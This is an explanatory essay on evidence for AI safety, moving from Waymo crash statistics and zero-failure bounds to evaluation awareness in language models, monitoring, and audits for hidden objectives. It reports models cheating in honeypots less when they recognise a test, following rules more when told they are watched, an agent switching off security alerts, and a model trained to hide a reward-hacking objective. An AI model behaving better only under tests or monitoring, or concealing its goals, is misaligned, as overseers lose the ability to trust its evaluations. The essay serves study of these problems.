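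The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers reviewed the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Collision Repair Mag reported that this left 64 Waymo crashes to compare with 900,509 human ones over about 222 billion miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. With 64 Waymo crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 60% to 76%.

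Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little, because Waymo's cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes overall, close to Waymo's own figure. IIHS is independent of Waymo, though Waymo's website quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

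### Which human drivers to compare with

Koopman (2025) warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to a mailing list for safety engineers, that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline. They could count only crashes that were mostly the car's fault, or compare driving in easy conditions with a human average that includes difficult ones. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and, to make driving conditions more comparable, adjusts the human rate to the parts of each city where its cars drive. Location matters a great deal, since the human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo cannot make a similar adjustment for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

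Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo admits that the true figure may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and the reduction in those is also 82%.

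The benchmark also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. This is the right comparison for a city that wants to know how the cars would change its current traffic. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a comparison with sober drivers, but Waymo says the data for that do not exist because nobody records how many miles sober people drive. Insurance claims allow a partial check against people driving better-equipped cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

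The result for injuries seems robust. To match Waymo's rate, a group of human drivers would have to be in injury crashes less than a fifth as often as average. But the record measures the cars together with the staff who advise them remotely in confusing situations, much as the Swedish screening trial tested a program together with radiologists.

Koopman also worries that a good average can hide a transfer of risk. A car might protect its passengers by driving in a way that endangers pedestrians. Waymo's figures count against this, because injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

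### What a run without failures proves

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to learn anything about them. Imagine a system that has passed n independent trials without a failure. If p is its chance of failing in any one trial, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run that long would happen only 5% of the time:

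(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

A system with a failure rate above 3/n would probably have failed at least once in n trials. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but a record without failures cannot show this on its own.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to cars. American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as a trial, the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show that its rate is no higher is:

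n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles needed to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Any deaths along the way would increase the distance needed. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet whose true death rate was 20% below the human one would need about 11 billion miles for a good chance of proving that it was safer at all.

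Waymo's total is now very close to 275 million miles, but Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for deaths, because it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The arithmetic supports this caution. If none of its crashes had been fatal, the upper limit would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the old national rate. With one death, 3/n becomes about 4.7/n and the limit rises to 1.75. (The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, since it includes motorways and country roads.)

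Waymo drove these miles in a commercial service, with members of the public in and around the cars. Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a company could prove its cars safe *before* release. Strigini (2025), in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, insists on separating this question from whether cars have been safe in service. Aviation authorities can see that most types of airliner have turned out to be safe, but when they certify a new type, they have to decide whether it will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design. Waymo's record is strong evidence about its past service, but that evidence did not exist when the service first carried passengers.

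The same bound applies to a software agent. Suppose a company tests a customer service agent on 10,000 requests and finds no serious mistakes. The upper limit on the agent's failure rate is then 3 in 10,000. If customers make a million requests a day, the test result is compatible with 300 serious mistakes a day. The company would need 3 million tests without a serious mistake to bring the limit down to one a day.

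### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Regulators want catastrophic failures of critical aircraft systems to occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

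Road deaths are common by comparison. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the American rate is about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, and the aircraft requirement is about 270 times stricter. A large fleet can drive 3.7 million hours in service.

Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem either, because the common faults show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows this with test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

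In practice, engineers rely on more than test results. They have reasons for confidence before testing starts, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof, and Littlewood and Strigini treat testing as evidence that should change this confidence. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an agent never makes a particular catastrophic mistake, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it makes the mistake once in a million uses. After 10,000 clean tests, she should be 90.1% sure. If the 10% chance were instead of a mistake once in a thousand uses, the same tests would almost completely reassure her. So for very rare failures, nearly all of her confidence has to come from something other than the tests.

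Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, look back on the debate and find that the basic message still holds. Faster computers allow far more simulated testing, but engineers must then ask whether they can trust the simulation and the program that checks the results. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them. What testing can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the money available to collect more of it.

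### When the trials don't count

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the customer service company's 10,000 tests were 100 situations, each worded 100 ways. If the agent responds to each situation the same way whatever the wording, the company has run only 100 independent trials. The upper limit rises from 0.03% to 3%, or 30,000 serious mistakes a day. Cars in a fleet that run the same software can also fail together. If a power cut turns off every traffic light in a city and the software handles junctions without working lights badly, hundreds of cars may fail within minutes. A safety record that includes no power cuts would not reveal this weakness, however many miles it covers.

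Test conditions must also resemble the conditions in which a system will be used. Waymo's record comes from cities with hardly any snow, so it's poor evidence of how safely its cars would drive in Minneapolis in January. Some AI systems can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so even a test that otherwise matches ordinary use may be poor evidence of how they will behave.

The third assumption is that the system does not change. Koopman notes that every software update, perhaps as often as weekly, and every change in the streets where the cars drive may invalidate earlier experience. Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it may be than the old one. Strictly speaking, n must therefore be counted again from zero after each update.

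Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because each version alone has too few. Its results suggest that past updates have gone well. An earlier study found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and the figure is now 82%, even though Waymo's cars drove at least a third of their total distance in the first half of 2026. This is good evidence that Waymo has a reliable process for producing driving software, but weaker evidence about the newest version, which could be less safe than earlier ones.

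How quickly a new software version can build its own safety record depends on how common the harm is. Suppose Waymo updated its software once a month. In early 2026 its cars were driving about 17 million miles a month. Over that distance, average human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars would have about 11 at their usual rate, so a release that drove only as well as people do would stand out within weeks. But a month without a death would only put an upper limit of about 18 deaths per 100 million miles on the release's death rate, roughly 16 times the national rate for human drivers, and the next update would arrive before more driving could narrow that range.

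Waymo says it uses the crash record only to check releases afterwards. Before it uses a new version, it tests the software against a set of criteria and relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This approach is sensible, but it means that for each new release, the public depends on evidence that the company collects and assesses.

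### What Cruise left out

Companies do not always share such evidence. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

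Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the company showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned what happened next from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to show regulators the whole video without explaining it, but that poor internet connections may have interrupted it. The staff did not mention the dragging, and Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

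This was opacity through secrecy, which Burrell distinguishes from opacity through complexity. Regulators didn't need to understand the car's neural networks to see that it should not have driven off with a person under it, but they did need to see the end of the video. Engineers with the car's data could also find the fault without tracing the networks' calculations. The engineering firm Exponent found that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact, which made its software pull the car over. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change that response.

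Omissions of this kind distort the record of rare harms most. If Waymo had left three injury crashes out of its count of about 183, the overall reduction would barely change, but if it had left out three crashes with serious injuries, the true number of such crashes would be twice the published one. (There is no evidence that Waymo has done either.) Other companies also withhold the mileage needed to interpret their crash counts. IIHS identified 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but could not calculate a rate because only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. IIHS concluded that the federal system for collecting crash data is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

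### Where a record is enough

Waymo's injury record comes close to what computational reliabilism requires, and it justifies relying on the cars in the places where they have driven, even though nobody can fully explain their decisions. The record can justify this because road injuries are frequent enough to count and leave evidence that a company cannot easily hide. Hospitals treat the victims, the police write reports and insurers receive claims. A faulty triage assistant leaves much less evidence. If it places a patient too low in the queue and he dies, his family may never suspect the program.

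The size of the harm matters as much as its frequency. Suppose the customer service agent's worst mistake is to issue a wrong refund of $40. After 10,000 clean tests, the company can expect to lose at most about $12,000 a day, and it can watch its accounts and switch the agent off if the losses grow. Now suppose the company also lets the agent delete customer records. The upper limit on the failure rate is still 3 in 10,000, but a single failure could permanently destroy data before the company had learned how often the agent fails.

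It would do better to take away the permission, or to keep a copy of the records where the agent cannot reach it, because either measure limits the damage however the agent makes its decisions. When a system needs the dangerous power to do its job, as an aircraft's flight controls do, it cannot build up a long enough clean record in time. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that society must either do without such a system or openly accept a less demanding safety requirement, at least in the system's early years of use. They regard this as a political decision about acceptable risk, and object to engineers making it by claiming more than they can prove by testing.

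## Models that can tell they are being tested

Most evidence about language models comes from invented situations, such as a simulated mailbox at a fictional company, whereas a driverless car builds up its record on the streets where people use it. The 3/n bound on failure rates applies to language models only if they behave the same way in these situations as in real work, and current models can often distinguish the two.

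Evaluation awareness is a model's sensitivity to signs that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave differently in tests than in use. The term doesn't imply consciousness. Nobody intended the care home's program B to react to the day of the week, but it did, and a model can likewise react to features that are more common in tests than in real work. In an early example from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus commented during a retrieval task that someone might have inserted the text as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention.

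Published figures on evaluation awareness measure different things, so they are easy to misread. A model may be able to recognise tests when asked to, but rarely do so unprompted. It may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

### How researchers measure it

The simplest method is to ask the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to come from a genuine need. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test, so four out of five gave 0.8.

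Li and colleagues report AUCs ranging from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model had the highest AUC. Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests, as Constantin reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

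These scores depend on the researchers' choices. Questions chosen because they work well on one model can understate another's AUC by up to 0.08, which is more than half the gap between the best and worst models. The models also rated real conversations as less test-like when a Claude model had written the answers. If models answer honestly, asking them should give an upper limit on how often they notice tests spontaneously, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. Li and colleagues say nobody has tested whether models do answer honestly.

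Researchers can also count how often a model mentions, unprompted, in its chain of thought that it may be in a test. Usually a second model grades the text. *Value Leakage* (2026) instructs its grader to count even hedged remarks, such as "this might be a test". The count gives a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test, because it may do so without writing about it.

The best-known figure of this kind comes from a September 2025 paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. They examined an experimental stretch of reinforcement learning that was part of the training of OpenAI's o3. The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 2% of samples early in the run and 20.6% late in the run. (Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its makers intend, while capability tests check what it can do.)

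Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, explain that this part of the training aimed only at capabilities, came before any safety training, and included no alignment tests. On capability tests the same count stayed at zero, so the model hadn't simply learned to mention alignment tests everywhere. They also tracked "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. Metagaming rose on both kinds of test. In one scenario it rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning cannot explain the whole increase.

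A third method looks in the model's internals for signs that it recognises a test. Anthropic used it on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card (the report a company publishes about a model's tests), reports internal signs of recognition in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. About 6.8% of turns (single responses by the model) showed clear internal signs, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In only 0.3% of all turns did the model both show clear signs and write about a test, so someone who read only the text would have missed about 96% of the turns with clear signs.

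By November Anthropic was using a narrower definition. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signs connect the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, the highest share among Anthropic's recent models.

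| Models | Figure | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| o3 during capability training | 2% early, 20.6% late | Samples on alignment tests whose written reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training | 20%, rising to 80% | Written signs of awareness |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 29% | Test transcripts with internal signs of recognition |
| Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | 32%, 35%, 36% and 43% | Test transcripts in which internal signs connected recognition to a choice |

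The rise from 32% to 43% is probably meaningful, because Anthropic reports those four figures on the same scale. The difference between 29% and 43% is much harder to interpret. Even for a single model, the choice of test can affect the rate more than anything else. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, recalled that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a test in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases, while Apollo Research, where he works, had reported rates of up to a third in some of its scenarios.

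### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's ability to recognise tests is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves. Hobbhahn describes an experiment from the Apollo and OpenAI paper that examined whether it does. Hidden misbehaviour became more common when the researchers removed remarks about a test from a model's reasoning, and less common when they inserted such remarks from another transcript. Recognition therefore explained some, but not all, of the good behaviour.

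*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a post by peralice on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar result. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, as the blogger Zvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The test used a honeypot, a task that deliberately offers a chance to cheat, and peralice added one sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

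Fable 5.2 had also looked remarkably honest on a larger set of honeypots, where it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, it cheated there too. Peralice calls these findings, from a couple of days' work, very tentative, and a single control task is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, Fable 5.2's low cheating rate in honeypots is not a good measure of its honesty in ordinary work.

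Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. On 3 November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of six OpenAI models in a test called "Respecting warnings" and in similar situations from the records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six succeeded less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the reasoning included a mention of a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

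The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain the result. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match the tests to real cases.

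The real cases are also a concern, because a model that mistakes real work for a test might behave carelessly, assuming its actions have no consequences. This may be rare overall. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found and confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex conversations, whereas Hsu and Arnesen had picked real cases that resembled their test.

Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, but thought the effects on its behaviour were modest. In June, the company found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little idea of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An assessor needs that information because she cannot correct a test score without knowing whether it is too high or too low.

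### Two policies with the same test results

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what passing a test can prove about a model that may react to signs of a test. He defines a test regime as a finite procedure that determines which exchanges with the model an evaluator can observe. A policy gives the probability of each action the model could take, given the exchange so far and anything else the model can detect, including signs of a test. Two policies are indistinguishable under a regime if each possible set of test records is as probable under one policy as under the other.

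His theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes the model's behaviour in only a finite set of exchanges.
2. The possible policies include some that depend on signs of a test.
3. At least two possible policies agree in all the tested exchanges and differ in some others.

It concludes that no behavioural test in that regime can establish which of these two policies the model has.

The proof begins with the probability of a test record, which is the probability of the evaluator's inputs multiplied by the probability of the model's responses. The inputs come from the same procedure under both policies, and the third assumption makes the responses equally probable too. Every record therefore has the same probability under both policies, and so does any score the evaluator calculates from the records. Repeating the tests would not help the evaluator tell the policies apart.

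Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulation in which programs have to cross a grid containing deadly lava. Guardrails always lined the bridge across the lava in tests, but only half the time in use. Over 100,000 test runs each, a robust program failed 0.009% of the time, and a program whose caution depended on the guardrails failed 0.008%. In use, the robust program failed 0.024% of the time and the other program 48.381%. He also built a small language model that behaved differently in tests and in use, to show that a real network can behave this way.

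### How much difference a leak permits

The theorem says that two policies may differ outside the tests, but not by how much. For that, Santos-Grueiro derives a limit from the amount of information that the context leaks. A model has no direct knowledge of whether it is in a test. It has only the context, meaning the text and other signals it receives:

test or use → context → behaviour

The behaviour therefore cannot depend on the difference between test and use more strongly than the context does. Let I be the information that the context carries about whether this is a test. Let V be the largest difference, for any behaviour, between its probability in a test and its probability in use. If test and use are equally likely beforehand, the information in the behaviour is at least V²/2 and at most I, so:

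V²/2 ≤ I

V ≤ √(2I)

The unit of I is the nat, a measure of information equal to about 1.44 bits. A context that always gave the test away would carry about 0.69 nats. Suppose a test is so realistic that its context leaks only 0.005 nats:

V ≤ √(2 × 0.005) = √0.01 = 0.1

A behaviour that appears in 1% of test cases could then appear in up to 11% of real ones. For a customer service agent with a million requests a day, those 10 percentage points are 100,000 requests a day. The leak would have to be a hundred times smaller, at 0.00005 nats, to bring the limit down to one percentage point. Once the leak reaches 0.5 nats, the formula no longer limits the difference.

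The AUC figures give a rough idea of how much current tests leak. If d is the largest gap between how often a detector flags tests and how often it flags real conversations, its AUC cannot exceed ½ + d − d²/2. An AUC of 0.89 therefore requires a gap of at least 53 percentage points, so the context must leak at least 0.14 nats, 28 times as much as in the example. This is only an estimate for tests in general, because Li and colleagues showed the models complete transcripts and took the real conversations from public sources. Even so, the bound allows very large differences in behaviour when leaks are that large.

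The limit describes what is possible but doesn't measure how likely it is. A model might receive a very obvious sign of a test and still behave exactly as usual.

### What the theorem rules out

Most of the theorem's conclusion is already in its third assumption, that a well-behaved policy and a badly behaved one can behave the same way in every test. If they can, the tests cannot tell them apart. The proof doesn't depend on evaluation awareness, since the same reasoning applies to a pocket calculator that gets one untested sum wrong.

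Evaluation awareness matters because it removes the usual remedy for such hidden faults. If the calculator's owner tests it on a random sample of her real sums, the 3/n bound limits how often it can be wrong, even if she doesn't know where the error is. But if the tests carry signs that distinguish them from real work, they are not a random sample of it, and the bound doesn't apply no matter how many tests the evaluator runs.

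The value of a passed test therefore depends on how plausible the badly behaved policies were beforehand. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that an agent behaves well everywhere, a 15% chance that it behaves badly everywhere, and a 5% chance that it behaves well only in tests. An agent that behaves badly everywhere passes the test 2% of the time, and the other two kinds always pass.

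| Policy | Before the test | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves well everywhere | 80% | 93.8% |
| Behaves badly everywhere | 15% | 0.4% |
| Behaves well only in tests | 5% | 5.9% |

The test was very informative, because it almost eliminated the openly bad agent. But the odds between the other two policies are still 16 to 1, and more tests of the same kind will not change them. Certifying that the agent behaves well everywhere would require other evidence against the third policy. Santos-Grueiro similarly calls passing a test necessary but insufficient evidence of alignment, and denies that his result makes tests useless or that good behaviour implies deception.

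There is no agreed way to choose the 5%. One might expect training to favour simple policies, and a policy that treats tests differently seems more complicated than one that doesn't. Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary training methods produced his demonstration model easily. This shows that such policies are possible, but he was trying to produce one, so it doesn't show that they are likely to arise by accident.

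Results from ordinary training are mixed. Apollo and OpenAI removed examples with signs of evaluation awareness from one small training run, but Hobbhahn says that awareness increased anyway. During the o3 run, the model reasoned more and more about tests and grading, yet Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that its rate of misbehaviour rose or stayed about as high as before in many of the alignment tests, so awareness can apparently grow a good deal without improving behaviour in tests. The experiments on behaviour mostly show shifts in the rate of misbehaviour, sometimes large, rather than a clean switch between good and bad conduct. A sensible assessor would probably assume that behaviour often depends partly on signs of a test, and would want strong evidence before assuming that it depends on them entirely or not at all.

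### Tests that resemble real use

If clues in a test let a model behave differently than it would in real use, evaluators can try to reduce those clues. OpenAI has built tests from anonymised real conversations. In one method, evaluators remove the last answer from a real conversation and let the new model write its own, so the user's words, typing errors and half-finished thoughts are genuine.

Li and colleagues examined conversations rebuilt in this way. Even after a model had rewritten the last nine messages, its judgement of how test-like a conversation seemed still varied with which company's model had taken part in the original. This shows that rebuilding leaves traces, though it doesn't prove that models recognise rebuilt conversations as tests. The problem grows when the model can use tools, such as a search engine or a file system, because the evaluator has to simulate the tools'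 replies. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that inconsistencies in those replies can reveal the simulation, and that a test realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

To seem realistic, a test also has to fit the model's mistaken beliefs. Models are often wrong about the current date, so a test with the correct date can look fake to them. Hobbhahn recalls a scenario for OpenAI's o4-mini that involved its successor. The model concluded in its reasoning that the next model had to be GPT-5, and his team had to change the whole set-up before it treated the story as plausible.

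Some evidence suggests that realistic tests improve behaviour in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during internal use, which led the company to build new tests. OpenAI says that when the model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. Comparing test results with real use is the right approach, although this comparison comes from the developer and concerns kinds of failure that had already happened. Realism alone may not be enough. The British government's AI Security Institute found encouraging results in its sabotage tests, but it points out that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when success was very likely, and the tests might never create such an opportunity.

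An evaluator also cannot easily show that a test is realistic enough. If a model fails to distinguish the test from real use, the evaluator learns only that this model, with these questions, did not recognise it. The context may still contain clues that it is a test, which different questions or a newer model would reveal.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring avoids the problem of invented situations because it examines real work. It can also quickly reveal a large gap between test results and real performance. Suppose the triage assistant's rate of unacceptable decisions is estimated at 1% from tests, but is actually 11% in the hospital. A random sample of 1,000 real decisions would contain about 110 bad ones instead of about 10. The hospital would see the difference within days, even if it didn't know whether the assistant had recognised the tests or the tests had left out difficult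 patients.

During limited internal use of OpenAI's long-task model in 2026, staff saw kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access to the model and then began to monitor whole sequences of its actions, since an action that looks harmless alone may be part of a harmful plan.

Monitoring detects a failure only after it has happened, which may be too late for a patient wrongly sent home. A limited release puts fewer people at risk, but it also makes rare failures less likely to appear. The reviewer also has to recognise the failure, which is hard with triage decisions.

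Signs of monitoring can affect a model just as signs of a test do. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes an experiment by Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues with ten models, several of them fairly old and small. The researchers gave each model a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy, and told it either that someone might monitor its answers or that nobody would. On average, the models followed the rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often when told they might be monitored. Telling a model this outright is much cruder than any cue in ordinary use, but the result suggests that a company should monitor all of a model's work, or a random part that the model can't identify.

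An agent can also interfere with monitoring without any such calculation. In one case at OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security alerts and switched them off.

### Measuring and suppressing recognition inside the model

Internal measurements can show which test results are suspect. If 43% of transcripts contain signs that recognizing the test influenced the model's choice, an assessor can check whether the model behaved worse in the other 57%. The two groups may contain different kinds of test, though, which could also affect the comparison. The measurements may also miss forms of recognition that the investigators don't know about.

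Researchers can also suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. They find a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies signs of a test, reduce it while the model works, and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using patterns associated with fake or suspicious content. Hobbhahn reports that the model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. This is better evidence that awareness of testing affects behaviour than a correlation between the two, because the researchers changed one and observed the other.

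The effect was smaller with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic, quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reported modest increases in some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. The model may therefore be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in real life than the tests suggest. But suspicion may also help the model recognise dishonest users. If so, suppressing it removes a protection the model would still have in real use, and the altered model looks worse than the one people will use. Zvi thinks it should not be hard to find out which explanation is right.

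The suppression was also incomplete, because it reduced what Opus 4.6 wrote about tests but had much less effect on recognition that the model didn't write down. Even if misbehaviour had not increased, Anthropic could not have concluded that the model's good behaviour didn't depend on recognising a test, because some recognition remained.

Santos-Grueiro thinks internal evidence is the most natural way around his theorem, since two policies may produce the same outputs through different calculations. He doesn't claim that current interpretability tools can give firm guarantees. These tools also require white-box access, and the companies that built the leading commercial models give it to few outsiders.

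## Audits for a hidden objective, with and without access to the model's internals

If a model may recognise tests, an assessor can't rely on its test results and may try instead to find out its objective. To check that her methods work, she has to try them on a model whose objective somebody already knows. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They challenged four teams of researchers to discover what was wrong with it, and three succeeded.

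### An audit with a known answer

In an auditing game, one group creates a model with a known fault, and auditors investigate the model without knowing what the fault is. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* recommends such games as a way to check auditing methods, because with an ordinary model nobody can tell whether an audit has missed something.

The hidden objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Suppose developers reward the triage assistant whenever nurses rate its explanations highly, and nurses tend to prefer long explanations. The assistant may learn to write long ones whether or not they help. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), Marks and colleagues also trained their model to conceal its objective, so an auditor could not discover it just by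 asking.

Marks and colleagues used two techniques that rely on the format of a chat model's input. That input is a text with markers showing whose turn it is, and the model normally continues it by writing the assistant's turn. In "user persona sampling", the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead. In text completion, the auditor leaves out the markers and gives the model plain text to continue. A model that has learned to withhold information when it writes as the assistant may output it in either case. Neither technique requires access to the model's internals, but both require more control over the input than an ordinary chat window offers.

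### Reading features and searching the training data

A network's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, few of which mean much on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this list into "features", many of which respond to a recognisable subject, such as government regulation or computer code. An auditor can see which features are active while the model reads a question or writes an answer.

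Interpretability tools give an auditor ideas about what to test. In an example from Anthropic, an automated auditor used them to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then checked and found that it did. Without the tools, an auditor would have had no particular reason to ask about bottled water.

The other helpful method was semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning rather than exact wording. Suppose a feature related to health insurance is active whenever the triage assistant ranks patients, although the hospital's principles forbid it to consider ability to pay. The auditor could search the training data for passages about wealthy patients and might find several hundred old notes that explain why a private patient went first. She would then know roughly where the fault came from, which would help the developers repair it. Changing patients'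 insurance details and watching the rankings would confirm the fault but not reveal its source.

These two methods depend on different kinds of transparency, and a company could grant one and refuse the other. An auditor needs white-box access to read the model's features, and she needs records of the model's development to search its training data.

### The limits of four teams

Three successes among only four teams are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99% (the 95% interval). The result shows that auditors can find a hidden objective, but it is poor evidence of how often they will. Anthropic admits that auditors differ in skill and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. A team also can't do the same audit both with and without access to the model's internals, because it knows the answer after the first attempt.

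The teams knew there was something to find, which made the search much easier because a team that had found nothing knew it had to continue. The auditor of an ordinary model has to decide when to stop, and the model may have no hidden objective at all. Researchers had also planted the objective, whereas objectives that arise by accident in ordinary training may be vaguer or leave fewer traces in the training data.

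### Automated auditors play the same game

Anthropic later built three AI agents that each do part of an audit. Unlike a human team, an agent can repeat the same game from scratch any number of times, so researchers can measure how much a particular tool helps.

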